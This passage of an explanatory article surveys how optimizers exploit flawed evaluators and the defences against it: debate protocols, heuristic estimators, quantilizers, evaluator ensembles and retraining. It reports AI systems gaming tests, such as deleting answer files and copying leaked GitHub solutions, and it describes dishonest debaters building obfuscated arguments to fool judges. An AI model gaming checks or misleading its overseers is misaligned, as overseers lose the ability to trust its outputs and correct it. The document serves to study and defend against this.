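Many famous exploits have nothing to do with approximation. A practical way to tell is to ask whether the same calculation, done with more inputs, shorter steps or more digits, would reduce the error:

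| Exploit | Cause | Would a finer calculation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures gain speed by twitching | Time steps too long | Yes |
| A patch works only for the tested file names | Too few test inputs | Yes |
| Creatures fly into the air when two of their corners touch | Mistake in the collision code | No |
| A program deletes the files with the right answers and gets full marks | Test code mishandles missing files | No |
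| A sorting program always returns an empty list | Tests check only that the output is in order | No |

The empty list exploited a wrong goal, because the tests checked exactly what their designers had written down. A case from a 1997 simulation of aircraft landings is harder to classify. An evolutionary algorithm found that enormous braking forces exceeded the largest number the program could store and counted as zero, which earned a perfect score. A format with more digits would have helped, but so would a single line of code to detect the overflow.

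Leaked answers are a flaw in how a test is set up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Formal proof checkers can have similar weaknesses. In one of Rajan's attacks, the proof checker Lean accepted a proof after the attacker's code had switched off its central check.

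The distinction affects how much computation a repair requires. Blocking a website or correcting the collision code can remove an exploit completely with almost no extra computation. In the spring example, making the steps one tenth as long takes ten times as much computation and still leaves about 10% too much energy over the period in which the original steps added 170%.

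## Can an evaluator avoid exploitation by an optimizer with more computing power?

An evaluator can always reduce its errors by calculating more, but an optimizer with a bigger computer may still find the errors that remain. Bets on mathematics show how hard it would be to prevent this completely. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a bookmaker with coherent prices must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who has worked out the digit can take money from a bookmaker who hasn't. To rule out all such losses, the bookmaker would have to know every theorem in advance.

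### Prices that efficient traders cannot beat forever

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a prediction market with a $1 contract for every sentence in a formal language. A slow program proves theorems one after another, and the prices should reflect what it will prove before it does.

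The traders are computer programs. On day n, each one decides what to buy and sell at the current prices, and its running time may grow only polynomially with n. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose the market always charged 15 cents for claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader could sell one share, wait for a proof to settle the bet, and sell another. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, this would earn an average of 5 cents per bet forever. A market that meets the criterion must therefore move its prices for these claims towards 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

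To find such prices, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues runs more of the possible traders each day. It gives each trader a fixed budget, adds their orders together, and looks for prices at which the combined order cannot make money. For example, suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.60 − p) shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars, and another buys 30 × (0.20 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 30 cents, the first buys 3 shares and the second sells 3, so the market takes on no risk. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader wins $2.10 from the second and can bet more in future.

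If the orders do not cancel at any price, the market charges $1 for what the traders want to buy or pays nothing for what they want to sell, and they cannot profit from either. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist if the orders change smoothly with the prices. The algorithm finds them only approximately, but each day it allows half the loss it allowed the day before, so it loses at most $1 in total to the combined trader. If any single trader made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, because the other traders can lose only their budgets.

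The criterion permits any finite loss, so a trader could take a million dollars from the market's early mistakes and then never profit again. The guarantee applies only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes, and only to traders within the time limit. The market also needs far more computing power than the traders, because it has to run every trader it defends against and then search for prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. A limit on the total number of mistakes would do little to protect an overseer who might approve one disastrous action, especially if the optimizer has more computing power.

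### Estimates based on arguments

A logical inductor learns from the results of past bets. It would eventually rely on a kind of argument that had predicted well, but it has no built-in way to recognize a good argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for an algorithm that can recognize one. Their heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. A proof checker, by comparison, provides no information about a claim until someone supplies a complete proof.

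The best guess relies on a presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until an argument shows how they are connected. For example, roughly one number in nine is prime around 10,000. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, we would expect about one pair of primes that differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning predicts about one pair that differ by 1, but that estimate falls to zero once someone points out that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

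Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has seen, and knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

An optimizer could mislead even an ideal estimator with true arguments by choosing which ones to present. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 unknown numbers, each +1 or −1. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. If 45 of the numbers are +1 and 55 are −1, the true sum is −10. An optimizer that proves the values of only the 45 positive numbers moves the estimate to +45. The problem gets worse as the sum gets longer. With 10,000 such numbers, the true sum is typically within about 100 of zero, but an optimizer can move the estimate to around 5,000.

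An opposing advocate does not necessarily fix this. Suppose 30 of 90 numbers are +2 and the other 60 are −1, so the true sum is 0. The estimator still starts from 0, because such numbers average 0. If two advocates take turns revealing one number each, every pair of turns raises the estimate by 2 and then lowers it by 1. After 30 turns each, the estimate is +30. The second advocate could correct this with another 30 arguments, but Christiano and colleagues give an example with an infinite sum in which the debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true value is finite. They also describe a quantity known to lie between −1 and 1 for which new arguments can keep moving the estimate back and forth between those limits.

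To resist selection, the estimator would have to account for how someone chose the arguments, as well as what they prove. If it were told that the advocate in the first example would reveal every +1, it could infer that the remaining 55 numbers were all −1 and get the right answer. This is like correcting for the optimizer's curse, but it requires a model of the optimizer, which the paper's heuristic estimators lack.

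In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed AI safety via market making, which trains one model to predict what a person will believe about a question after seeing all the arguments. A second model looks for the argument that would change this prediction the most. Suppose the first model predicts that the person will end up 70% confident that a drug is safe. The second model might find a withdrawn trial that lowers the prediction to 20%, then a flaw in that trial that raises it to 60%. With training, the first model should learn to predict the final figure from the start, like a market price that already reflects the news. A one-sided argument would then have little effect if its rebuttal is available. But the scheme predicts what the person would end up believing, so it gives a wrong answer whenever the person finds a false argument convincing and no rebuttal changes their mind.

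### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds a seventh requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its high estimates tend to be too high, it should already have lowered them. The shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse makes this kind of correction.

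Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and once all 20 digits are known, the sum is 78. If someone asks the estimator beforehand to predict its estimate after seeing the first digit, it should answer 90, because it has no reason to expect the estimate to rise rather than fall.

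This principle is hard to turn into a useful definition. One version requires the estimator to pass such tests when it estimates its own outputs. But a programmer could add a special rule for questions about the estimator, which would satisfy the definition without improving any other estimate. Another version requires errors to average zero over a known collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. Christiano and colleagues tried this version on two problems. For products of correlated, normally distributed quantities, they proved that calculating a linear estimator, the simplest kind, is #P-hard. For the permanent of a table of numbers, they found an estimator that meets the definition but sometimes gives a negative answer when every number in the table is positive, although the true permanent must then be positive. They concluded that this version was unlikely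 to succeed.

Even a perfect definition would not protect an evaluator from an optimizer that can calculate more. The estimate of 90 is sensible for someone who has computed none of the 20 digits and cannot predict its error, but someone who has computed them all knows that it is 12 too high.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An overseer may not need to calculate the answer if two powerful AI systems check each other. In a debate, the systems defend opposite answers and break their arguments into ever smaller claims, until a person can judge a single claim directly. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, an honest one could always find the false step in a dishonest argument, but real debaters may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

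Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely difficult. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits this claim into two subclaims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but cannot tell which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting until there are a million ranges, at most two of the subclaims are false, so checking one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

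The two researchers thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They were more worried by experiments in which people debated physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim and moves on to the next one. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about one in 1,000, but neither side knows which ones are false.

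The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument in the experiments already had around 30 steps when the debaters had worked out less than half of it. If an argument needs all of its 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 37% sure of the conclusion. The judge may therefore be unable to tell an honest debater who says every step is fine from a dishonest one who says the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

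### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, Alice, states an answer, and the other, Bob, gives the probability that the current claim is true. In each round, Alice breaks that claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's last probability was too high or too low. Bob then gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. If the probability has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she earns points in proportion to the change, and otherwise she loses them. She then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probability.

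Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 99% chance of being empty. If Alice picks a range and says that 99% is too low, she will usually be right and gain one point. But one time in 100, she will pick the range with the factor and lose 99 points. Unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is, she gains nothing on average, so Bob can reject her false argument without finding the flaw in it.

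Bob could use the same trick against a true argument with 100 necessary steps by saying that the conclusion is certainly false but each step has a 99% chance of being true. Alice may know that all the steps are true, but she can gain only one point by saying so. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For an argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

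Now suppose the claim is "most studies support this drug", and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If Bob denies the claim, he must either understate the probability that the supporting studies are right, by about 25 percentage points on average, or contradict himself. Either way, Alice can pick out a large error. The points available grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so what Alice wins when she finally exposes his error outweighs her earlier losses.

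If the argument is d levels deep, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following limits on Alice's average score:

$$\text{honest Alice} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any Alice facing a good Bob} \le \frac{P(\text{her answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The first limit holds only if the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim in it. The second doesn't depend on these conditions, so an unstable argument may cause the overseer to reject a true answer but should not make it advantageous to argue for a false one. Mathematical claims often depend on every step, so the paper suggests that they could go to a formal proof checker instead.

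η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power, and it has to be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and d is 5, that is 1/4,096. The size of the Bob in the proof grows in proportion to 1/η² and, for q subclaims per round, to q × 2^(3q). With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. A trained Bob might manage with much less, but the theorem does not show that an estimator can be weaker than the optimizer. The person who judges the last claim can be weak, while Bob needs at least as much computing power as Alice.

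The second limit also holds only on average over many questions, and the proof constructs Bob after Alice has chosen a strategy. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had a mistake because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the statement above uses the corrected definition.

### Random checks that work against any optimizer

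*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, replaces the bets with random checks. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, gives the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims. Bob calculates how sensitive the rule is to errors in Alice's answers. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge, and Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

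Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when in fact most do not. She must then be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she lists as supporting it. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie. Alice must then defend the lie in the next round, where Bob again has at least a one in four chance. More delicate arguments are much harder to check:

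| Alice's argument | Sensitivity (ρ) | Chance of catching a lie, one round | Chance over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two thirds in favour | 4 | at least 1 in 4 | at least 1 in 1,024 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | at least 1 in 50 | at least 1 in 312 million |
| All of 100 steps needed | 100 | at least 1 in 100 | at least 1 in 10 billion |

In the first case, about 4,700 repetitions would catch a false answer with 99% probability, whereas a complete check of an argument with 99 papers at each of five levels would take 9.5 billion judgements.

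The guarantee holds for every individual question, whatever Alice does, so extra computing power does not help her lie. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument, not know which subclaims are false. As in the Miller–Rabin primality test, the random choices come too late for an adversary to plan around them.

This is the clearest case in which an evaluator can withstand a more powerful optimizer, but the agreed rule must be right and the person must judge the last claim correctly. An argument whose steps are all true but whose rule is wrong would pass every time. An honest Alice also needs a stable enough argument and must know the answers to all its subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that this limitation is hard to escape, because any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^d.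 Like the k² limit on fixed sketches, this limit comes from missing information.

### Training models to debate

These theorems show which strategies would win, but not whether models would learn them in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on questions about long reading passages. A stronger model judged the final claims. Neither Alice nor Bob learned reliably. The 1-billion-parameter Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. In an example from the 3-billion-parameter models, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

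Guan and Hou describe this as a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not simply a matter of scale. Their evidence does not settle whether they are right. Alice's policy hardly moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, so she had barely begun to respond to any incentive. The models were very small by current standards, the judge's verdicts were noisy, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. Bob also learned from the judge's labels for the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol he learns from the points Alice wins or loses. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory. They used shallow debates and no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they did not test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

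Arcadia Alignment, a research group that also runs debate experiments, points out that most public experiments use debate only to help a judge evaluate answers, and do not train against it. The group worries that on questions that are hard to verify, training could make models more persuasive faster than it makes them more accurate.

### Opponents who reason more deeply

An optimizer can also gain an advantage by predicting the evaluator better than the evaluator predicts it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study players who reason about each other to a fixed depth. A depth-0 player treats its opponent as something that merely reacts. A depth-1 player works out what a depth-0 player will believe, a depth-2 player does the same for depth 1, and so on. No player can correctly model an opponent who reasons more deeply, because it would have to model that opponent's model of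 its own thoughts.

One of the test games is a repeated ultimatum game. A sender offers to split some money with a receiver, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. A deeper sender can work out which offers will give the receiver a false impression, and then exploit that impression. This can happen even if the receiver updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, because the rule only compares explanations the receiver has considered, and the true one is not among them.

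Their remedy is to have the receiver check whether the sender's behaviour fits any explanation. Suppose the receiver has decided that the sender picks whole-dollar offers at random from $0 to $9. If the next ten offers are all below $3, the chance of that under the receiver's theory is about six in a million. The receiver can conclude that something is wrong without knowing what the sender is doing. It then stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, for example, refusing offers costs the sender money too, so the threat of refusal can deter manipulation.

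Alon and colleagues tested this in the ultimatum game and in a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the payoffs. In both games, the detector reduced exploitation by deeper reasoners and made the outcomes more equal. The deeper reasoner still has an advantage because it can try to stay within the range of behaviour that the detector accepts, but this limits how much it can take. A detector that is too sensitive will misclassify honest opponents as deceivers. Both games are small and have known rules, so a player can calculate what normal behaviour looks like. An overseer of a language model would first have to decide what to expect from an honest model that knows more than the overseer does.

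## Which defences reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

Some defences suit only one kind of evaluator. Fresh randomness protects spot checks, arbitrage removal protects market makers, sound arithmetic protects formal verifiers, and debate can help when a person can judge an argument in small pieces. People who rely on a reward model or an AI judge need more general defences. They can limit the search, mark down doubtful scores, correct the evaluator while the optimizer is exploiting it, or try not to build a system that aims for high scores.

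### Limiting the search

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep a policy close to its starting point, and Gao and colleagues found that they worked equally well. Early stopping takes less computation, but developers must check some outputs by a more reliable method to know when to stop, because the score doesn't show when the true value has peaked. A KL penalty limits the policy's change only on average across outputs, so it can allow the policy to make a few very bad outputs millions of times more probable, as Kwa and colleagues showed.

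A quantilizer limits how much the probability of each option can increase. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that careful people would come up with, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of it. No option becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever errors the evaluator makes.

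Taylor's example of unintended harm is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million trusted trading plans would cause a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then have at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash per decision, whereas a maximizer would choose a crash-causing plan every time if it had the top score. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the quantilizer's risk could still reach nearly 10%.

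The price is a weaker search. If true values and errors are both standard normal, a random pick from the top 1% of scores is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the top score among a million candidates. A smaller q recovers some of this loss but weakens the guarantee. In the example of the 100 plans, where the worthless one scores 8, a quantilizer with equal trust in every plan would do as follows:

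| q | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.15 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0 |

With q = 0.01, the top fraction contains only the worthless plan. The guarantee still holds, but it only caps the plan's probability at 100 times its original 1%, which is 100%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, in which harder optimization seems to improve performance until it suddenly fails. It also raises the questions of where the trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate its expected error. One answer is to record people doing the task and imitate their highest-scoring attempts, but then the system will rarely find a plan that no person would have tried. A quantilizer that improves itself or builds a successor also has no particular reason to make the new system a quantilizer.

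*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related guarantee for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose 1,000 states show a reward of at least 0.8, but the true reward in 100 of them is 0. In the simplest case, an agent that spreads its time evenly over the 1,000 states earns a true reward of at least 0.72 on average, while a maximizer might stay in one of the 100 forever and earn nothing. The guarantee is weak if the agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

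### Scoring cautiously

Another approach is to subtract an estimate of the uncertainty from each score. If no error is larger than the estimated uncertainty, the reduced score is a lower bound on the true value. As with the lower bounds in variational inference, the loss from choosing the option with the highest reduced score is then at most the gap between the best option's true value and its lower bound. That gap is at most twice the best option's uncertainty, however uncertain the evaluator is about bad options.

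This rule penalizes good options that are unfamiliar. It also fails if the evaluator is confidently wrong. The rule would reject the worthless plan among the 100 only if that plan's penalty were more than 2 points larger than the best honest plan's. A reward model that misses the worthless plan's flaws may also assign low uncertainty to it, which would make the penalty small.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an answer's rarity under the original model as the warning sign. They start with a bound on how much best-of-n can lose compared with an ideal policy. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

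$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

In the first term, C measures how rare good answers are. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the original model, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. The second term is the limit given earlier on best-of-n's overestimate, where ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.2 with 100 candidates and 1 with 10,000.

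Their method, inference-time pessimism, draws a batch of answers and sets a threshold on the score. It never returns an answer below the threshold. Above it, an answer's chance of being returned is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Under a KL penalty, that chance grows exponentially with the score. In the example of the 100 plans, with both methods adjusted to give an average score of about 5.1, the KL penalty picks the worthless plan about 12% of the time and the pessimistic method about 5%. The average true value is 4.2 with the KL penalty and 4.7 with the pessimistic method.

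Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right setting, the pessimistic method's loss is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the earlier numerical example, and doesn't grow with the number of candidates. No method that only samples and scores answers can improve on this bound in general by more than a constant factor. The pessimistic method needs about 300 candidates in that example, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

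The right setting depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly as good when the ideal policy doesn't make any single answer vastly more probable. Since the guarantee is proportional to ε, it is weak when the reward model is poor on ordinary answers.

### Ensembles of evaluators

If several evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. For k evaluators whose errors each have variance s² and a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the average error is

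$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Averaging nine evaluators with independent errors would leave 11% of a single evaluator's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 56% remains, slightly more than with two independent evaluators, and adding evaluators cannot bring it below 50%. Computation grows in proportion to the number of evaluators.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the earlier best-of-n limit for normal errors, √(2v ln n) for an error with variance v, also applies to an ensemble with no constant bias if its errors meet a condition that rules out heavy tails. With s = 1 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.7 for a single evaluator, 2.8 for the nine correlated ones and 1.2 for nine independent ones. The limit applies to adaptive search only if the errors still meet that condition given everything the optimizer has already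 learned, which is hard to guarantee.

Disagreement between the evaluators is a poor way to detect exploitation because it measures only the errors they don't share. If all nine give the worthless plan 8 points, subtracting their disagreement or using the lowest score still leaves it with 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can ever detect a shared error from the scores alone, because the scores would be identical if the plan really were worth 8.

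This explains the mixed results of earlier experiments. According to Afrin and Shihab, two 2023 studies, one by Coste and one by Eisenstein, found that ensembles often reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein's study found that ensembles worked better if their members differed before reward-model training. But the members still shared some errors, which optimizers exploited.

An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares. But if researchers use a stronger judge as the standard, any noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect with two outside measures whose errors are independent. A program that checks answers exactly and a separate AI judge might qualify, but two closely related language models probably would not.

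### Retraining on checked outputs

An evaluator is likely to be wrong about the outputs an optimizer selects, so people can check some of those outputs and retrain the evaluator on the results. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this defence on small programs built from six operations, such as "add 1" and "square". The task was to reproduce a hidden program's behaviour, and the true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which a candidate program gave the right output. The learned verifier predicted this reward without running the program, based on the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of operations appeared.

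With one candidate, the average true reward was 0.079. Selecting programs by running them raised it to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. With the learned verifier, the average true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising.

The verifier was then retrained over ten rounds, each time on the results of running the 32 programs it scored highest out of 512 generated. The true reward of the top selection rose from 0.154 to 0.306, whereas it fell to 0.125 with a verifier that never changed. Retraining also helped against a search that repeatedly altered a program to raise its score. After 250 steps, the true reward was 0.297 with retraining and 0.178 without it, compared with 0.869 when the search used the real tests. Even after retraining, the verifier was too simple to judge programs well.

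Reddy M and Karmakar also ran a larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs and success criteria set in advance. Retraining the verifier again beat keeping it fixed, by 0.312 to 0.180 with a weak verifier and by 0.358 to 0.272 with a stronger one. Retraining also held up against an adversary that moved to unchecked programs after every repair. But the fall in true reward did not clearly replicate. With the weak verifier, true reward levelled off at about 0.19, and with the stronger one it was still rising at 4,096 candidates. Of ten predictions, three failed, one passed only in part, and one had a faulty criterion.

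Their closest test to real training used reinforcement learning on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote short Python programs for 400 steps. A small KL penalty applied throughout. In two of the four runs, the researchers retrained the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent programs:

| Source of the reward | Final score | Final true reward | Highest true reward during training |
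|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Reward model retrained on an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Reward model retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed reward model, the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens. The AI judge's labels were off by 0.32 on average, which probably explains why they helped less than the test results did. Each result comes from a single run. Even the policy trained directly on the tests finished far below its peak, so exploitation of the reward model cannot explain the whole decline in the others. Part of the drop from peak to finish may be the optimizer's curse, since each peak is the highest of many noisy averages.

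The error on checked programs also didn't reliably show when exploitation was getting worse, as the researchers had hoped it would. The correlation was 0.06, far below the 0.5 they had set as the criterion for success. Retraining can therefore repair an evaluator without giving a reliable measure of how much exploitation remains.

The method of correcting the evaluator also matters. In tests with real AI judges of code, showing a judge a list of its past mistakes made it less accurate. A small model that learned to correct the judge's scores from features of the code reduced the error by 59%. Rescaling the scores to make them right on average cannot change which program wins, and in one test it increased the overestimate of the most overrated programs from 0.52 to 0.76.

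### Where to spend trusted labels

A label costs almost nothing when it comes from running a short program, but it is expensive when a physician has to review a medical note. Reddy M and Karmakar found that 150 labels on programs the verifier had selected helped more than 1,500 on random programs, and the larger replication found a similar saving in labels. With real Python code and one verifier for all problems, labels on selected programs did slightly worse than the same number on random programs. The researchers tested two explanations for the difference and ruled out both.

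*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that is accurate on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. Labelling the starting model's ordinary outputs will seldom reveal the errors that training later exploits. The paper therefore proposes envelope sampling, which first optimizes a copy of the model against the flawed judge, then samples outputs from the copy, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and labels those.

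In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization against the judge and 37.7% after. With 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the error rate after optimization was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Getting both a right and a wrong answer to all 58 questions took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary outputs. This ratio is close to what one would expect, since only about one in 32 ordinary outputs was wrong.

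A second experiment used only eight labelled medical notes to rewrite an AI judge's instructions. The original judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if the model had invented them. After training with instructions based on ordinary notes, 19.8% of the new notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The figure was 1.0% after envelope sampling and 1.6% before any training. The labels came from another AI model rather than from physicians, who would normally provide them. The method also requires an extra round of optimization, and its theory assumes a limit on the judge's error that usually can't be verified.

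Developers who use written scoring rubrics can look for exploits before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI system writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second system, which cannot see the rubric, checks whether the answer really is bad. If it is, a third changes the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a fourth reviews the change. This continues for up to seven rounds.

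On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics preferred the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual answer, accuracy rose to only 71.7%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but an AI judge scored those comparisons, and Yang and colleagues call them indirect evidence of less exploitation. The method avoids the cost of human labels by relying on an AI system to recognize bad answers, so any error the system shares with the rubric's author can remain uncorrected after every round.

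### Backtracking

A process verifier scores unfinished answers, which lets a language model favour promising steps as it writes. Small errors in these scores can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is acceptable and all acceptable strings should be equally likely. If the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%, a generator that follows it will choose a 52.4% of the time and b 47.6%. A string of 1,000 letters will then contain about 524 a's on average, although only 7% of correctly sampled strings would have at least that many.

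The VGB algorithm can also delete the last step. The weight on adding a particular step is the probability the language model gives that step times the verifier's estimate for the longer answer. The weight on deleting the last step is the verifier's estimate for the current answer. Overestimating a step therefore makes the algorithm more likely to add it, but then also more likely to delete it. In the long run the two effects cancel, and the probability of each complete answer depends only on the language model and the final verdict.

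The strongest guarantee assumes that finished answers are evaluated exactly and that the estimate for every unfinished answer is within a fixed factor of the true value. The algorithm's finished answers then follow the intended distribution as closely as desired. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about a million moves to produce a 100-step answer, or 10,000 in a modified version, compared with 100 for writing straight through. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker, and the algorithm may produce typical good answers less often than it should, though not drastically so.

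Rohatgi and colleagues tested a faster version of backtracking that stops at the first complete answer. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking brought the test cases' lengths closer to the intended distribution but made little difference on two other measures. The benefits generally required more computation. Backtracking addresses errors in guiding the search, but it cannot correct a final checker that accepts wrong answers, so it leaves most failures of reward models and test suites unsolved.

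### Agents that do not aim for high grades

Alex Turner argues against building an agent whose goal is to find highly rated plans and then trying to make the rating impossible to fool. He compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work with a child who wants to work hard. The first child gets what he wants if he finds a way to deceive his mother. The second can also make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for them.

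Turner objects to making high grades the agent's goal, but he accepts using grades in training. A reward can teach a system to pick up diamonds without making the reward its goal. He also accepts that the danger is small if the agent can choose from only a few simple actions. It becomes serious when the agent can search a huge range of detailed plans, because the evaluator must then grade even the most misleading one correctly.

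One reply is that a planner that understands the optimizer's curse would protect itself by considering its search method as well as its plans. It would predict that the highest-rated of all possible plans is likely to be one that the evaluator overrates, and would choose a different method.

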